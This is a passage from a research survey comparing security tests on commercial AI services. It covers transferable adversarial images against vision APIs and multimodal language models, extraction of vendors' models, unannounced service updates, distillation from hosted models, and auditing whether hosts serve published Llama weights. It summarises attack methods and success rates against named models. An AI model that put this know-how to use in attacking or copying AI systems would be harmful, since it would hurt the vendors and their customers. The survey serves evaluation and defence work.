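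**The earlier finding that simpler surrogates are better did not hold.** In the object task, ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers did equally well against the live services, while the 16-layer VGG network beat both the shallower and the deeper VGG networks by about 8 points. Demontis and colleagues, who reported the earlier finding, measured simplicity by how much a model's loss varies and how strongly training restrains the model, rather than by depth, so the disagreement may be about definitions. Mao and colleagues also found that a middle depth worked best when they attacked a VGG network on their own machine, so the result was not limited to live services.

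ResNet, VGG and Inception surrogates all worked about equally well against the live services. Su and colleagues had found a different pattern in laboratory models, where adversarial images made with VGG surrogates transferred to every model family and those made with other surrogates transferred only within their own. An attacker on the live services therefore does not need to guess which family a vendor uses, at least among these three.

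**Raising κ often failed to increase transfer to the live services.** A neural network computes a raw score for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities. κ is the gap between the raw scores of the wrong class and the next most likely class. Raising κ may have failed partly because raw scores have no natural scale. With two classes, a gap of 10 already gives the wrong class a probability above 99.99%, so a gap of 200 hardly changes the model's confidence. Images with larger gaps between probabilities did transfer better.

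Mao and colleagues also question the common assumption that attacks transfer better when the surrogate resembles the target. Surrogates pretrained on all of ImageNet were more accurate, so they were presumably more like the vendors' models. In the object task, using them raised the matching rate by 2.0 points but lowered the misclassification rate by 1.8 points. In the gender task, it raised both error rates. These results are hard to explain with a single measure of similarity.

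### Other object classes and newer attacks

Mao and colleagues used ten classes, a small sample of what customers photograph. *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (2022) tested an attack meant to make Google's service return one of five chosen labels. It succeeded for 23% of images when the target was a parachute and for 61% when it was a bulldog. For the bulldog, the researchers also accepted "Dog" and "Companion dog", which may explain part of the difference. Either way, a different ten classes could have given Mao and colleagues quite different averages.

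Mao and colleagues also used only conventional attacks published before 2017, as Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested 23 newer attacks and PGD on Google's service, with 100 images for each, and changed the top label for between 55% and 94% of the images.

The two sets of results are not directly comparable. PGD alone succeeded in 55% of cases in the test by Zhao and colleagues, compared with about 23% in the regression of Mao and colleagues, even though Zhao and colleagues allowed smaller changes to each pixel. The main reason is probably that Zhao and colleagues counted any change in the top label as a success, so a change from "Sports" to "Baseball" would count. The surrogates, photographs and dates also differed. *StyLess* (2023) used the same definition of success on 1,000 images and reported success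 rates of 75.6% and 85.2% for two attacks.

The test by Zhao and colleagues also provides a second comparison between the laboratory and a live service. In the laboratory, the DI attack fooled the DenseNet-121 network on 99.0% of images and the GAP attack fooled it on 82.1%. On Google's service, GAP did better than DI, at 80% to 65%. Attacks that use a trained network to generate the alterations, including GAP, did best overall in both settings. Broad differences between groups of attacks seem to carry over better than the ranking of individual attacks, though 100 images are too few to separate attacks that differ by only a few percentage points.

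Later work leaves little doubt that targeted attacks can succeed on live services. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) got the chosen label into Google's answer for 342 of 500 images, compared with 232 for an earlier method. *S4ST* (2024) attacked services from Google, Microsoft and Baidu, with average success rates of 69.6% using one surrogate and 91.7% using several. It also tested unaltered photographs on Baidu as a control, and none produced the chosen label. The matching rates of Mao and colleagues, 10% at most, lack such a control. Given the later results, they do not show what a skilled attacker could later achieve.

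### Later comparisons of vision services

*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) compared four Chinese services under several attacks. The table shows the percentage of images that each service still labelled correctly under three of these attacks.

| Service | Unaltered images | MI attack | NI attack | GRA attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
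| Alibaba | 81.3% | 44.8% | 40.3% | 25.3% |
| Huawei | 64.3% | 25.0% | 49.8% | 34.2% |
| Baidu | 48.5% | 29.7% | 26.4% | 14.6% |
| Tencent | 47.0% | 24.7% | 26.4% | 17.5% |

Baidu and Tencent got more than half of the unaltered images wrong, so most of their errors under the MI attack were not due to the attack. Mao and colleagues had found that Alibaba and Baidu were similarly accurate on unaltered photographs when each service had its own dictionary. Baidu's low accuracy on unaltered images here may therefore be due more to how the researchers matched labels than to its model.

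The ranking also changes with the attack. Of the four services, Huawei lost the most accuracy under MI (39 points) and the least under NI (15 points). The MI result may be unusual, since Huawei kept the highest accuracy under NI, GRA and two other attacks.

Researchers still do not agree on what counts as a successful attack. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports two success rates for Baidu. One counts images whose top label is wrong, and the stricter one counts images whose correct label is missing from the top five. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review of more than a hundred transfer attacks, proposes a standard framework for evaluating them. A shared definition would make papers easier to compare, but researchers would still have to match each vendor's labels to their own classes.

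### Language models that accept images

Many customers now send pictures to general-purpose language models instead of labelling services. These models answer in free text, so researchers need a judge rather than a dictionary to decide whether an attack worked. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) altered 1,000 photographs so that a model would describe a different, chosen picture. GPT-4o then scored the similarity between the model's descriptions of the altered photograph and the chosen picture, and the attack counted as successful if the score was at least 0.5 out of 1.

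In August 2026 the team tested three attacks on recent models, including these:

| Model | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |

All three attacks succeeded least often against GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 looked weaker than Gemini 3.7 Flash under M-Attack-v2 and stronger under the other two. In the team's main experiment, on slightly older models, an attack called AdvDiffVLM produced yet another order, succeeding on 5.5% of images with Gemini 3.5 Flash, 11.6% with GPT-5.5 and 32.4% with Claude Opus 4.8. As with the labelling services, a customer who saw results for only one attack could choose the wrong vendor for protection against another.

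The success threshold also affects these results. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports a 0% success rate for AdvDiffVLM against Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a threshold of 0.9. Jia and colleagues reported 27.7% for an attack of that name on the same model. The threshold does not explain the whole difference, because the average similarity scores do not depend on it and were also far apart (0.043 and 0.297). The teams may have run the attack with different settings, or their judges may have scored differently.

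A new version of a model may be harder or easier to fool. The success rate of the IAU-FOA attack fell from 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 75.6% on Claude Opus 5, but rose from 77.6% on Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports an increase in success rate from 69.2% on Claude 4.6 to 76.5% on Claude 4.7.

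A vendor could also change the attack's success rate without replacing the model. When Jia and colleagues smoothed the altered images with a simple filter before sending them, IAU-FOA's average success rate on six commercial models fell from 85.5% to 60.5%. They tested 100 pairs of images per model.

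## Model extraction across vendors, data sets and years

Tramèr and colleagues copied models from Amazon and BigML in 2016, but they used different data for each vendor, so nobody could tell which vendor's models were easier to copy. In *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited*, Liang, Pang and colleagues (2023) sent the same face images and texts to several vendors' ready-made services, and used recorded answers to estimate how the results changed between 2020 and 2022. They made the live queries in 2023 and published the study at a security conference in July 2024.

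Their attack sends the service many inputs and trains a neural network to reproduce the service's labels and confidence scores, whereas the attack on Amazon's logistic regression solved equations for the model's parameters. The team tested the attack on two tasks, recognizing emotions in faces and judging the sentiment of a text, with six data sets.

| Data set | Task | Content |
|---|---|---|
| KDEF | Emotion | People posing with exaggerated expressions |
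| RAFDB | Emotion | Varied faces from the internet |
| EXPW | Emotion | Faces at social events |
| FER+ | Emotion | Small black-and-white pictures of faces |
| IMDB | Sentiment | Strongly positive or negative film reviews |
| Yelp | Sentiment | Restaurant reviews, including mixed ones |

For each data set, the team sent 80% of the items to the service and tested the copy on the other 20%. It mainly reported fidelity, the share of test items on which the copy and the service agree. A copy can have high fidelity but low accuracy, because it also repeats the service's mistakes. Among Amazon's emotion results, the copy built from KDEF had the highest fidelity and the lowest accuracy.

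The choice of measure also affects comparisons between studies. CloudLeak, a 2020 study, copied the face-analysis service Face++ using KDEF and reported 81% fidelity and 58% accuracy. Liang and colleagues' copy had lower fidelity (74%) but higher accuracy (66%). CloudLeak tested its copy on synthetic images, which may explain part of the difference.

### Differences between vendors

The table shows the fidelity of copies that the team built and tested on the same data set.

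| Data set | Amazon | Face++ | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDEF | 77.78% | 73.61% | Not available |
| RAFDB | 63.53% | 66.76% | 85.01% |
| EXPW | 71.09% | 68.40% | 84.31% |
| FER+ | 63.20% | 64.29% | 80.36% |
| IMDB | 84.30% | Not applicable | 86.35% |
| Yelp | 90.88% | Not applicable | 92.18% |

Liang and colleagues give 83.98% for Microsoft on RAFDB in their text, but in their detailed results that figure is for a copy built from EXPW and tested on RAFDB.

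Microsoft's services were the easiest to copy on all five data sets with results. Microsoft's lead over Amazon was 21 points on RAFDB but only 2 points on IMDB. Amazon was easier to copy than Face++ on KDEF and EXPW but harder on RAFDB and FER+.

#### Possible explanations

Liang and colleagues suggest three reasons for the differences: the number of output classes, the vendors' training data, and the processing before and after the model. Amazon's emotion service had eight classes, while the other services and the data sets had seven. With an extra class, the copy's predictions can differ from the service's in more ways. But Face++ had seven classes and its results were close to Amazon's, so the extra class probably accounts for little of the 21-point gap. The team could not test the other two explanations because the vendors' training data and processing are hidden.

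A fourth possibility is that Microsoft's service was more accurate. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, trained three image classifiers on their own machines and copied each of them. The copies reproduced 95% to 98% of the originals' correct answers but only 21% to 51% of their mistakes. Let a be the accuracy of the original, c the share of its correct answers that the copy repeats, and m the share of its mistakes that the copy repeats. The fidelity is then

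F = a·c + (1 − a)·m

If two services have the same c and m, their fidelities differ by

F₁ − F₂ = (a₁ − a₂)(c − m)

*HAPI*, the collection of commercial predictions from 2020 to 2022, includes accuracy figures for the two seven-class services. On RAFDB in 2022, Microsoft was right 71.7% of the time and Face++ 61.2%. With the values of c and m that Oliynyk and colleagues measured, this 10.5-point gap in accuracy would produce a gap of about 5 to 8 points in fidelity, but the actual gap was 18 points. Even if a copy repeated every correct answer and no mistakes, accuracy would explain only 10.5 of those 18 points, so something else must have made Microsoft's answers easier to learn.

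The vendors' results may also come from different years. Microsoft had withdrawn its emotion service before the team could query it, which is why it has no KDEF result. Its other emotion results therefore almost certainly come from *HAPI*, which recorded only the highest confidence score for each face. *HAPI* has no emotion data from Amazon, so Amazon's results must come from the 2023 queries, which returned scores for every class. Less detailed scores usually make copying harder, so they probably did not cause Microsoft's high fidelity. But the comparison between Microsoft and Amazon still involves different dates and different levels of detail in the scores.

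#### How the attacker's skill changes the gap

For text, the team could query both vendors in 2023. It used two language models, XLNet and RoBERTa, as copies and trained them with different optimizers, the rules for adjusting a network's parameters during training. Some of the copies were pre-trained on a large collection of text. The table shows fidelity on IMDB.

| How the attacker built the copy | Amazon | Microsoft | Gap |
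|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet, Lion optimizer | 84.30% | 86.35% | 2 points |
| XLNet, SGD optimizer | 71.69% | 84.49% | 13 points |
| RoBERTa, Lion optimizer | 81.20% | 86.55% | 5 points |
| RoBERTa, SGD optimizer | 42.93% | 65.75% | 23 points |
| Smaller XLNet, pre-trained | 84.50% | 86.19% | 2 points |
| Smaller XLNet, not pre-trained | 36.39% | 65.78% | 29 points |

In this experiment, the copy of Microsoft's model had higher fidelity in every row, but the gap was small when the attacker trained the copy well. Poor training produced large gaps that made Amazon's service look much harder to copy. These should not reassure Amazon's customers, because a serious attacker would use the better methods.

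### How the attacker's data changes the result

A copy that agrees with the service on one data set of faces may not agree with it on another. Liang and colleagues tested this by building a copy from each data set and measuring its fidelity on all the others. These are the results for Amazon's emotion service.

| Tested on | Built from KDEF | Built from RAFDB | Built from EXPW | Built from FER+ |
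|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDEF | 77.78% | 59.90% | 67.36% | 55.21% |
| RAFDB | 33.64% | 63.53% | 57.38% | 48.34% |
| EXPW | 37.35% | 48.03% | 71.09% | 53.14% |
| FER+ | 33.42% | 49.68% | 65.85% | 63.20% |

The KDEF copy of Amazon's service agrees with the original on 78% of KDEF faces but only 34% of RAFDB faces, probably because people in KDEF were told to exaggerate their expressions. A researcher who used only KDEF would have concluded that Amazon's service was easier to copy than Face++, and would have greatly overestimated how useful the copy was for ordinary photographs.

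The EXPW copy did much better on unfamiliar faces and even beat the FER+ copy on FER+. This may be because EXPW supplied more queries, about 27,000 compared with 12,000 for RAFDB and 3,000 for FER+. But the number of queries cannot explain why the FER+ copy reached 48% on RAFDB and the KDEF copy only 34%, since KDEF and FER+ supplied similar numbers.

Liang and colleagues conclude that the relationship between the two data sets matters much more than the service or the attack. Their Microsoft results make this claim look too strong. On RAFDB, the Microsoft copy built from FER+ reached 75%, a higher score than that of the Amazon copy built from RAFDB itself. The effect of the data also depends on the vendor. Copies built from Yelp reviews and tested on IMDB had a fidelity of 84.60% for Microsoft and 68.05% for Amazon, but the vendors were only 2 points apart when IMDB reviews were used for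 both steps.

#### Controlled tests of the attacker's data

In experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues, changing the attacker's data could reverse the ranking of models by how easy they were to copy. The three original models, all trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, were the small network SimpleNet and two versions of the larger ResNet-34, one trained from scratch and the other pre-trained on ImageNet. The attacker received only labels and used 45,000 queries to train a ResNet-18 copy.

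| Attacker's images | SimpleNet | ResNet-34, from scratch | ResNet-34, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.71% | 93.40% | 95.44% |
| CINIC-10, a similar but harder set | 87.83% | 89.64% | 91.76% |
| Images from an image generator | 78.78% | 77.28% | 74.00% |

The pre-trained ResNet-34, the most accurate of the three models, was the easiest to copy with real photographs and the hardest with generated images. The link between a model's accuracy and the fidelity of its copy therefore depends on the attacker having suitable data. This may help to explain why Zhang and colleagues, whose attack on public models was less well tuned, found that more accurate models produced worse copies.

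An attacker with poor data may overestimate how closely a copied model matches the original. The copy of the pre-trained ResNet-34 agreed with the original on 97.5% of held-out generated images, but on only 74% of real CIFAR-10 photographs. Researchers can make the same mistake if they report fidelity only on the kind of data they used for the attack.

Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues argue in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) that access to data like the original training data matters more than the attacker's method of choosing queries. A model's answers about unrelated pictures need not reveal how it classifies the relevant ones. To test this, they changed how their own models answered unrelated inputs without changing the models' normal behaviour. Attackers who lacked suitable data then needed many more queries.

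Shafran and colleagues also question whether copying saves money. They estimate that having CIFAR-10 labelled commercially would cost $2,000 to $2,400. One attack that needs no real images uses 20 million queries, which would cost $20,000 at the tenth of a cent per image that Microsoft charged for emotion recognition. At the prices in *HAPI*, an attacker who already had the RAFDB faces could have had 12,000 of them labelled for about $12 by Microsoft or $6 by Face++. The main expense for such an attacker is collecting the faces, which an honest competitor would also have to do.

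### Six earlier conclusions

Liang and colleagues compared their results with six conclusions from earlier research, most of which came from laboratory models.

| Earlier conclusion | Result on the commercial services |
|---|---|
| A copy with the same architecture as the original works much better | Most architectures worked about equally well |
| More complex copies work better | The effect depended on the task, and pre-training mattered more |
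| Semi-supervised learning, which also uses inputs the service has not labelled, saves many queries | It helped, but less than in the laboratory |
| Active learning, which selects the most informative inputs to send, saves many queries | It brought small gains and some losses |
| Sending adversarial examples improves the copy | Fidelity often stayed the same or fell |
| Altering the confidence scores protects the model | Coarser scores lowered fidelity only slightly |

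The team considers the conclusion about adversarial examples contradicted and the other five partly contradicted. Some of these tests are more direct than others.

The results for semi-supervised and active learning are the most informative, because the team also tested both methods on its own CIFAR-10 model. Semi-supervised learning raised fidelity on that model by 7 to 30 points when queries were limited, but the average gain against the commercial services was about 1 point for Microsoft and 6 points for Amazon. Active learning gained 3 to 10 points on the team's model, while its effect against the services ranged from −1.4 to +0.8 points. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) made the original claim about semi-supervised learning, and its attacks assume that the attacker can collect natural, unlabelled data.

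These comparisons do not isolate the effect of moving from a laboratory model to a commercial one, because the task also changed from everyday objects to faces. Microsoft's service also left less room for improvement, since the ordinary attack reached 69% fidelity on RAFDB with only 256 queries, compared with 35% on the CIFAR-10 model. The team could have separated these explanations by also attacking an emotion classifier it had trained itself.

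The test of architecture is less direct, because the earlier claim was about matching the original's architecture and the vendors do not disclose theirs. Liang and colleagues therefore could not tell which of their copies matched. They could show only that the choice of architecture made little difference, since four of the five network families they compared gave similar results and only AlexNet, a design from 2012, was clearly worse. Oliynyk and colleagues knew the architecture of their originals and reached a similar conclusion. With 1,000 queries, a ResNet-18 copied the original ResNet-34, which had been trained from scratch, better than another ResNet-34 did (82.50% against 78.74%). With 45,000 queries, the two were nearly equal.

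Pre-training helped much more with text than with faces. It raised the fidelity of the RoBERTa copy of Amazon's sentiment service from 54% to 79%, but only slightly improved the copies of the facial emotion services.

#### Adversarial examples as queries

CloudLeak sent adversarial examples to commercial services on the theory that inputs near a model's decision boundary reveal more about it. Liang and colleagues found that the effect of such examples depended on the vendor and the data. One type raised fidelity on FER+ by an average of 5.6 points for Amazon. Another type lowered it from 68% to 23% for Face++ when the attacker had about 500 queries.

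The 68% may be misleading. The ordinary copy of Face++ had the same fidelity, 67.79%, after 8 batches of 64 queries and after 32 batches, and slightly less, 64.29%, after all the queries. A copy that gives almost every face the same label would produce this pattern. If a service labels two thirds of the faces neutral, a copy that always outputs "neutral" has a fidelity of 67% without having learned anything about faces. Researchers could rule this out by reporting the fidelity of such a constant answer for each vendor.

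Results for the ordinary attack also vary within the paper. With 32 batches of RAFDB faces, the copy of Amazon's service has a fidelity of 57% in the test of active learning and 46% in the test of adversarial examples. The training settings probably differed, but the 11-point difference is unexplained and larger than most of the effects the team was trying to measure.

The team also measured adversarial fidelity, the share of adversarial examples that get the same label from the copy and the service. It ranged from 13% to 24% across all the tests, while guessing among seven equally common labels would give 14%. So a copy that matches the service on most ordinary faces may still poorly predict the service's labels for adversarial examples.

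#### Coarser confidence scores

Google's emotion service returns one of five ratings, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", instead of exact scores. Liang and colleagues imitated this by grouping the scores of Amazon and Face++ into ranges. Fidelity fell by an average of 1.7 points for Amazon, while the change for Face++ ranged from −1 to +0.4 points.

This is good evidence that rounding alone would not have protected these two services against this attack. It is weaker evidence about the earlier conclusion, because the earlier defences altered the scores to mislead the attacker.

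### Changes between 2020 and 2022

*HAPI* lets researchers study how services change, because its compilers sent the same inputs to the same services in different years. It covers six tasks, with three commercial services for each. The compilers queried the emotion, sentiment and speech services in the spring of 2020, 2021 and 2022, and the others in the autumn of 2020 and early in 2022. Performance changed for more than 60% of the 63 combinations of service and data set.

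The changes were large enough to reverse a ranking. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the accuracy of the image-tagging service EPixel fell by more than 20 points, while Google's rose by 1 point and overtook it. A single service could also improve on one data set and get worse on another. Google's image tagging lost 1% on PASCAL and gained 3.7% on MIR over the same period.

Confidence scores can change separately from labels. Between 2020 and 2021, the confidence scores of Microsoft's speech service rose by about 32% on one set of spoken digits, although its accuracy fell slightly. A security test that ignores labels below a confidence threshold, as Mao and colleagues did with images, could therefore give a different success rate after an update even if the service still ranked the labels in the same order.

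Liang and colleagues built copies from each year's recorded answers and compared the copies' fidelity. The table includes the largest changes. Google's change in accuracy comes from *HAPI*.

| Service and data | Period | Change in fidelity of the copy | Change in accuracy of the service | Labels that stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, FER+ | 2020–2021 | +5.93 points | +3.03 points | 96.07% |
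| Microsoft, RAFDB | 2020–2021 | +1.10 points | −0.01 points | 99.76% |
| Microsoft, EXPW | 2020–2021 | +0.38 points | +0.03 points | 99.44% |
| Google, EXPW | 2020–2021 | −0.47 points | −1.1 points | 90.83% |
| Amazon, IMDB | 2020–2021 | −2.43 points | −1.08 points | 83.20% |
| Amazon, IMDB | 2021–2022 | −0.20 points | +0.12 points | 99.41% |

The share of labels a vendor changed is a poor predictor of the change in fidelity. Google changed 9% of its labels on EXPW, and the copy of its model was almost as faithful as before. Microsoft changed only 4% of its labels on FER+, but the fidelity of the copy of its model rose by 6 points.

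Fidelity for Microsoft rose by more than the changed labels alone could produce. If the attacker had kept the 2020 copy and compared it with the 2021 answers, fidelity could have changed by at most about 4 points, the share of labels that changed. The rest of the rise must come from the new copy, which learned from slightly different labels and scores. Microsoft's higher accuracy cannot explain the whole rise either, because by the formula above it would add at most 3 points if c and m stayed the same.

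For Amazon, a small change in accuracy hides many changed answers. *HAPI* recorded only whether Amazon's positive or negative score was higher, so every changed label either corrected a mistake or introduced one. Let x be the share of reviews that became right and y the share that became wrong:

x + y = 16.80%  y − x = 1.08%

This gives x ≈ 7.9% and y ≈ 8.9%. A researcher who tracked only Amazon's accuracy would have seen a fall of 1 point and missed that one review in six had a new label. Fidelity also fell, but Liang and colleagues found that the fall was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that Amazon's service had become harder to copy.

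#### Why the causes remain uncertain

The comparison over time has an important limitation. A real attacker in 2020 could have received a score for every class from Microsoft, but *HAPI* kept only the highest. Liang and colleagues filled in the others by dividing the remaining confidence equally. If s is the highest score and k the number of classes, each of the other classes gets

(1 − s) / (k − 1)

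Suppose that a service with seven emotions is 70% confident that a face is happy and 28% confident that it is surprised. The filled-in answer is 70% for happy and 5% for each of the other six emotions, so the copy is trained without the information that the face looked somewhat surprised. The measured fidelity therefore applies to an attack that uses reduced answers, and it might have changed differently for an attacker with the full scores. This method could not have detected an update that changed only the second-highest scores.

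The vendors also did not announce what they had changed. Liang and colleagues think Microsoft updated its model, perhaps with new training data, rather than its defences. The rise in accuracy makes this plausible. A fault in the team's method would probably have affected Google and Face++ too, but their accuracy on FER+ stayed the same in all three years. However, new training data, different image processing and a new way of calculating scores could all look similar to an outside observer. With one measurement a year, nobody can tell whether there was one update or several.

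Faults in the recorded data are a smaller concern. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) reports that one set of speech commands in *HAPI* has duplicate entries with conflicting predictions from the same service in the same period. It also reports that the 2022 results for Face++ on AFNET, a large collection of faces, could not be retrieved. The team used neither data set in its analysis of extraction.

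### Unannounced changes in vision services

Vendors were changing their services without notice before *HAPI* began. In *Losing Confidence in Quality* (2019), Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues followed the image-labelling services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft over 11 months in 2018 and 2019. They sent each service the same images about every 8 days in the two larger tests, and called the services A, B and C in the results to avoid bias.

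Most labels were stable, but in service A the top label changed for 16.19% of the images in a set of 1,650 photographs and for 5.85% in a public set of 5,000. A customer who monitored only the public set would have underestimated how much the service was changing for other images. The vendors did not tell customers about the changes, and the address customers sent their images to stayed the same.

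A change of this kind could look like a successful attack. Suppose a team records the correct labels for its photographs in March and sends altered versions in June. If the service has meanwhile changed its label for 6% of the unaltered photographs, the team may count those changes as successes. The team can avoid this by sending the unaltered photographs again in June.

The three services also rarely used the same top label. All three agreed on between 2.73% and 4.68% of images, depending on the image set. For one photograph of food, one service's top label was "carrot", another's was "spoon" and the third's was "indoor". The team compared the exact words, so some of the disagreement is only a difference in vocabulary. Mao and colleagues tried to solve the same problem with a separate dictionary for each vendor.

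Cummaudo and colleagues recommend that vendors let customers request the model from a particular date, and that each answer include an identifier for the model that produced it. Researchers could then repeat an attack on the same version, or compare two versions on the same day. Dated snapshots of language models serve a similar purpose (see the next section). Security findings about services without such snapshots should at least include the test date, although the date alone will not let anyone recreate the service.

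### Copying the abilities of hosted language models

Recent research on language models often measures how much a smaller model learns from a hosted model's answers, not how often the two agree. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small model that anyone can download, on the reasoning that each of three commercial models wrote out for mathematics problems. They then measured how many new problems the small model solved.

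| Training material | GSM8K (school problems) | MATH (harder problems) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |
| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |

The small model learned most from GPT-5.4 mini on the school problems and from Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the harder ones. Its scores with these two differed by less than 2 points on both tests, and each score is an average of only three training runs, so the reversal may be due to chance. It learned least from Gemini 3 Flash Preview on both tests.

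The type of problem mattered much more than the vendor. Compared with training on questions and answers alone, adding reasoning from any of the three models raised scores by about 50 points on the school problems and by 1 to 5 points on the harder ones. The experiment trained only one small model, so it does not show whether a larger one would benefit equally from all three vendors' reasoning.

The small model also learned less from summaries of the reasoning than from the full reasoning, and it generally learned least from final answers alone. A competitor could therefore learn more from one vendor's model than from another's equally capable model, simply because the first vendor shows its customers more of the reasoning.

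## The same language model under different hosts, versions and settings

Many companies sell access to Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable computers can host them. Suppose researchers attack Llama 3.1 8B at one company's endpoint and report a success rate of 20%. Other companies' customers may assume the figure applies to them because the product has the same name.

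A host can change a model's numerical precision, add a filter or set a different temperature without changing the model's name. The names of closed models are also imprecise. "GPT-4", for example, has referred to several snapshots. Even one snapshot with fixed settings may refuse a request one time and answer it the next.

### What differs between hosts

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, argue that customers buy a service rather than a model. They define a service by eight properties:

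S = (v, p, π, W, C, L, R, t)

Here v is the model version, p the provider, π the format of requests and answers, W the longest text the endpoint can handle, C the price, L the speed, R the reliability and t the time of measurement. Under this definition, the same model from the same provider is a different service in October and in December. The list has no separate entry for filters or numerical precision, although the paper mentions that both vary between hosts. A security researcher would need to add them.

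The data come from AI Ping, a platform that routes requests to different hosts of open models, and cover October to December 2025. AI Ping listed 29 providers, and 23 of them offered DeepSeek-V3/R1, the most used model family in the sample. Most prices for popular models were within 5% of the official price. Speed and the length of text that hosts accepted varied much more. The share of slow responses was below 0.3% at some providers and nearly 5% at others. Li and colleagues work for the company behind AI Ping, which may benefit from the finding that the choice of host matters.

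They did not attack the models or test whether different hosts gave the same answers, but some of the differences they found could distort a security test. A host with a shorter limit may cut off or reject a long attack that would have worked elsewhere. Some hosts also reported success but returned an empty answer after an error. Researchers have to decide how to count such answers, and counting them as safe makes a host that often fails to answer look safer than a reliable one. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of protective filters, counts every empty response as a refusal. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that counting missing answers as safe would lower one model's rate of unsafe answers to 11.7%.

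### Testing whether an endpoint serves the published model

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) gives a way to check whether an endpoint produces the same answers as the published weights. A benchmark score is a poor check because two systems can get the same number of questions right and still answer differently. Many benchmarks also look only at the model's most likely answer, whereas customers often use settings that select among several likely ones. The paper therefore compares the whole range of answers with a two-sample test, which takes a sample from each of two sources and assesses whether a single source could plausibly have produced both.

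The auditor first chooses a set of prompts, for example 25 unfinished paragraphs from Wikipedia. For each prompt, the auditor collects about ten answers from the published weights (P) and ten from the endpoint (Q). A rule called a kernel then scores how similar two answers to the same prompt are. The best of the rules that Gao and colleagues tested counts the positions at which both answers have the same symbol:

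k(y, y′) = Σ_i 1{y_i = y′_i}

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) combines three averages of these scores:

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)], both from P + E[k(y, y′)], both from Q − 2 · E[k(y, y′)], one from each

If the two sources are the same, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. If the sources differ, two answers from the same source tend to be more alike than answers from different sources, and the result is positive.

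Suppose a prompt has one-word answers, and the published model answers "Paris" 80% of the time and "Lyon" 20%, while the endpoint gives each answer half the time. Two answers from the published model match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two answers from the endpoint match with probability 0.5, and an answer from the published model matches one from the endpoint with the same probability. The discrepancy is the sum of the first two probabilities minus twice the third, or 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18.

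The auditor has only samples, and even two samples from the same model will rarely give a discrepancy of exactly zero. To find out how large a discrepancy chance alone can produce, the auditor repeatedly draws both samples from the published model and recalculates it. The endpoint fails if its discrepancy is larger than nearly all of these values. Alternatively, the auditor can pool the endpoint's sample with the published model's, split the pool at random many times, and compare the resulting discrepancies with the original one.

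Gao and colleagues first tried the method on models they had altered themselves. With about ten answers per prompt, it detected quantization or a hidden watermark in a median of 77.4% of tests. It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. A host that passes the test may therefore still have changed the model.

#### The audit of 31 endpoints

In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 endpoints from nine providers serving the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. They flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision and the 16-bit weights. By this standard, 11 of the 31 endpoints differed from the models Meta had published.

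| Provider | Endpoints tested | Endpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks AI | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Azure, Deepinfra and Together.ai | 4 each | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed as much from the published Llama 3 8B as GPT-3.5 Turbo did, with an MMD of 0.03 in both cases. In the paper's examples, Perplexity's answers were also more repetitive. A host could produce such answers from Meta's exact published weights by lowering the temperature without telling its customers, so the test does not show that Perplexity used a different model.

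The result also depended on the prompts. Fireworks' Llama 3.1 8B passed on the Wikipedia paragraphs but failed on programming tasks and general instructions, and Amazon's Llama 3 8B failed only on the instructions. When the paper appeared, only two of the nine providers disclosed changes that could affect the answers. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, which passed every test. The paper discloses this connection and adds that no provider saw the results before publication.

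#### Different answers and different security

The audit did not measure security, and a failed test is not evidence that a host is easier to attack. If one host refused a harmful request with "I can't help with that" and another with "Sorry, but no", the test would find a difference even though both refused. A watermark would also make an endpoint fail, even if it did not affect how the model handled harmful requests. Differences in maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) were only moderately related even to ordinary performance, accounting for about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gaps between endpoints on the programming tasks (R² = 0.392).

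An endpoint can also pass and still differ in security, because the test averages over the chosen prompts. If π(x) is the share of prompt x in the test, then

MMD = Σ_x π(x) · MMD_x

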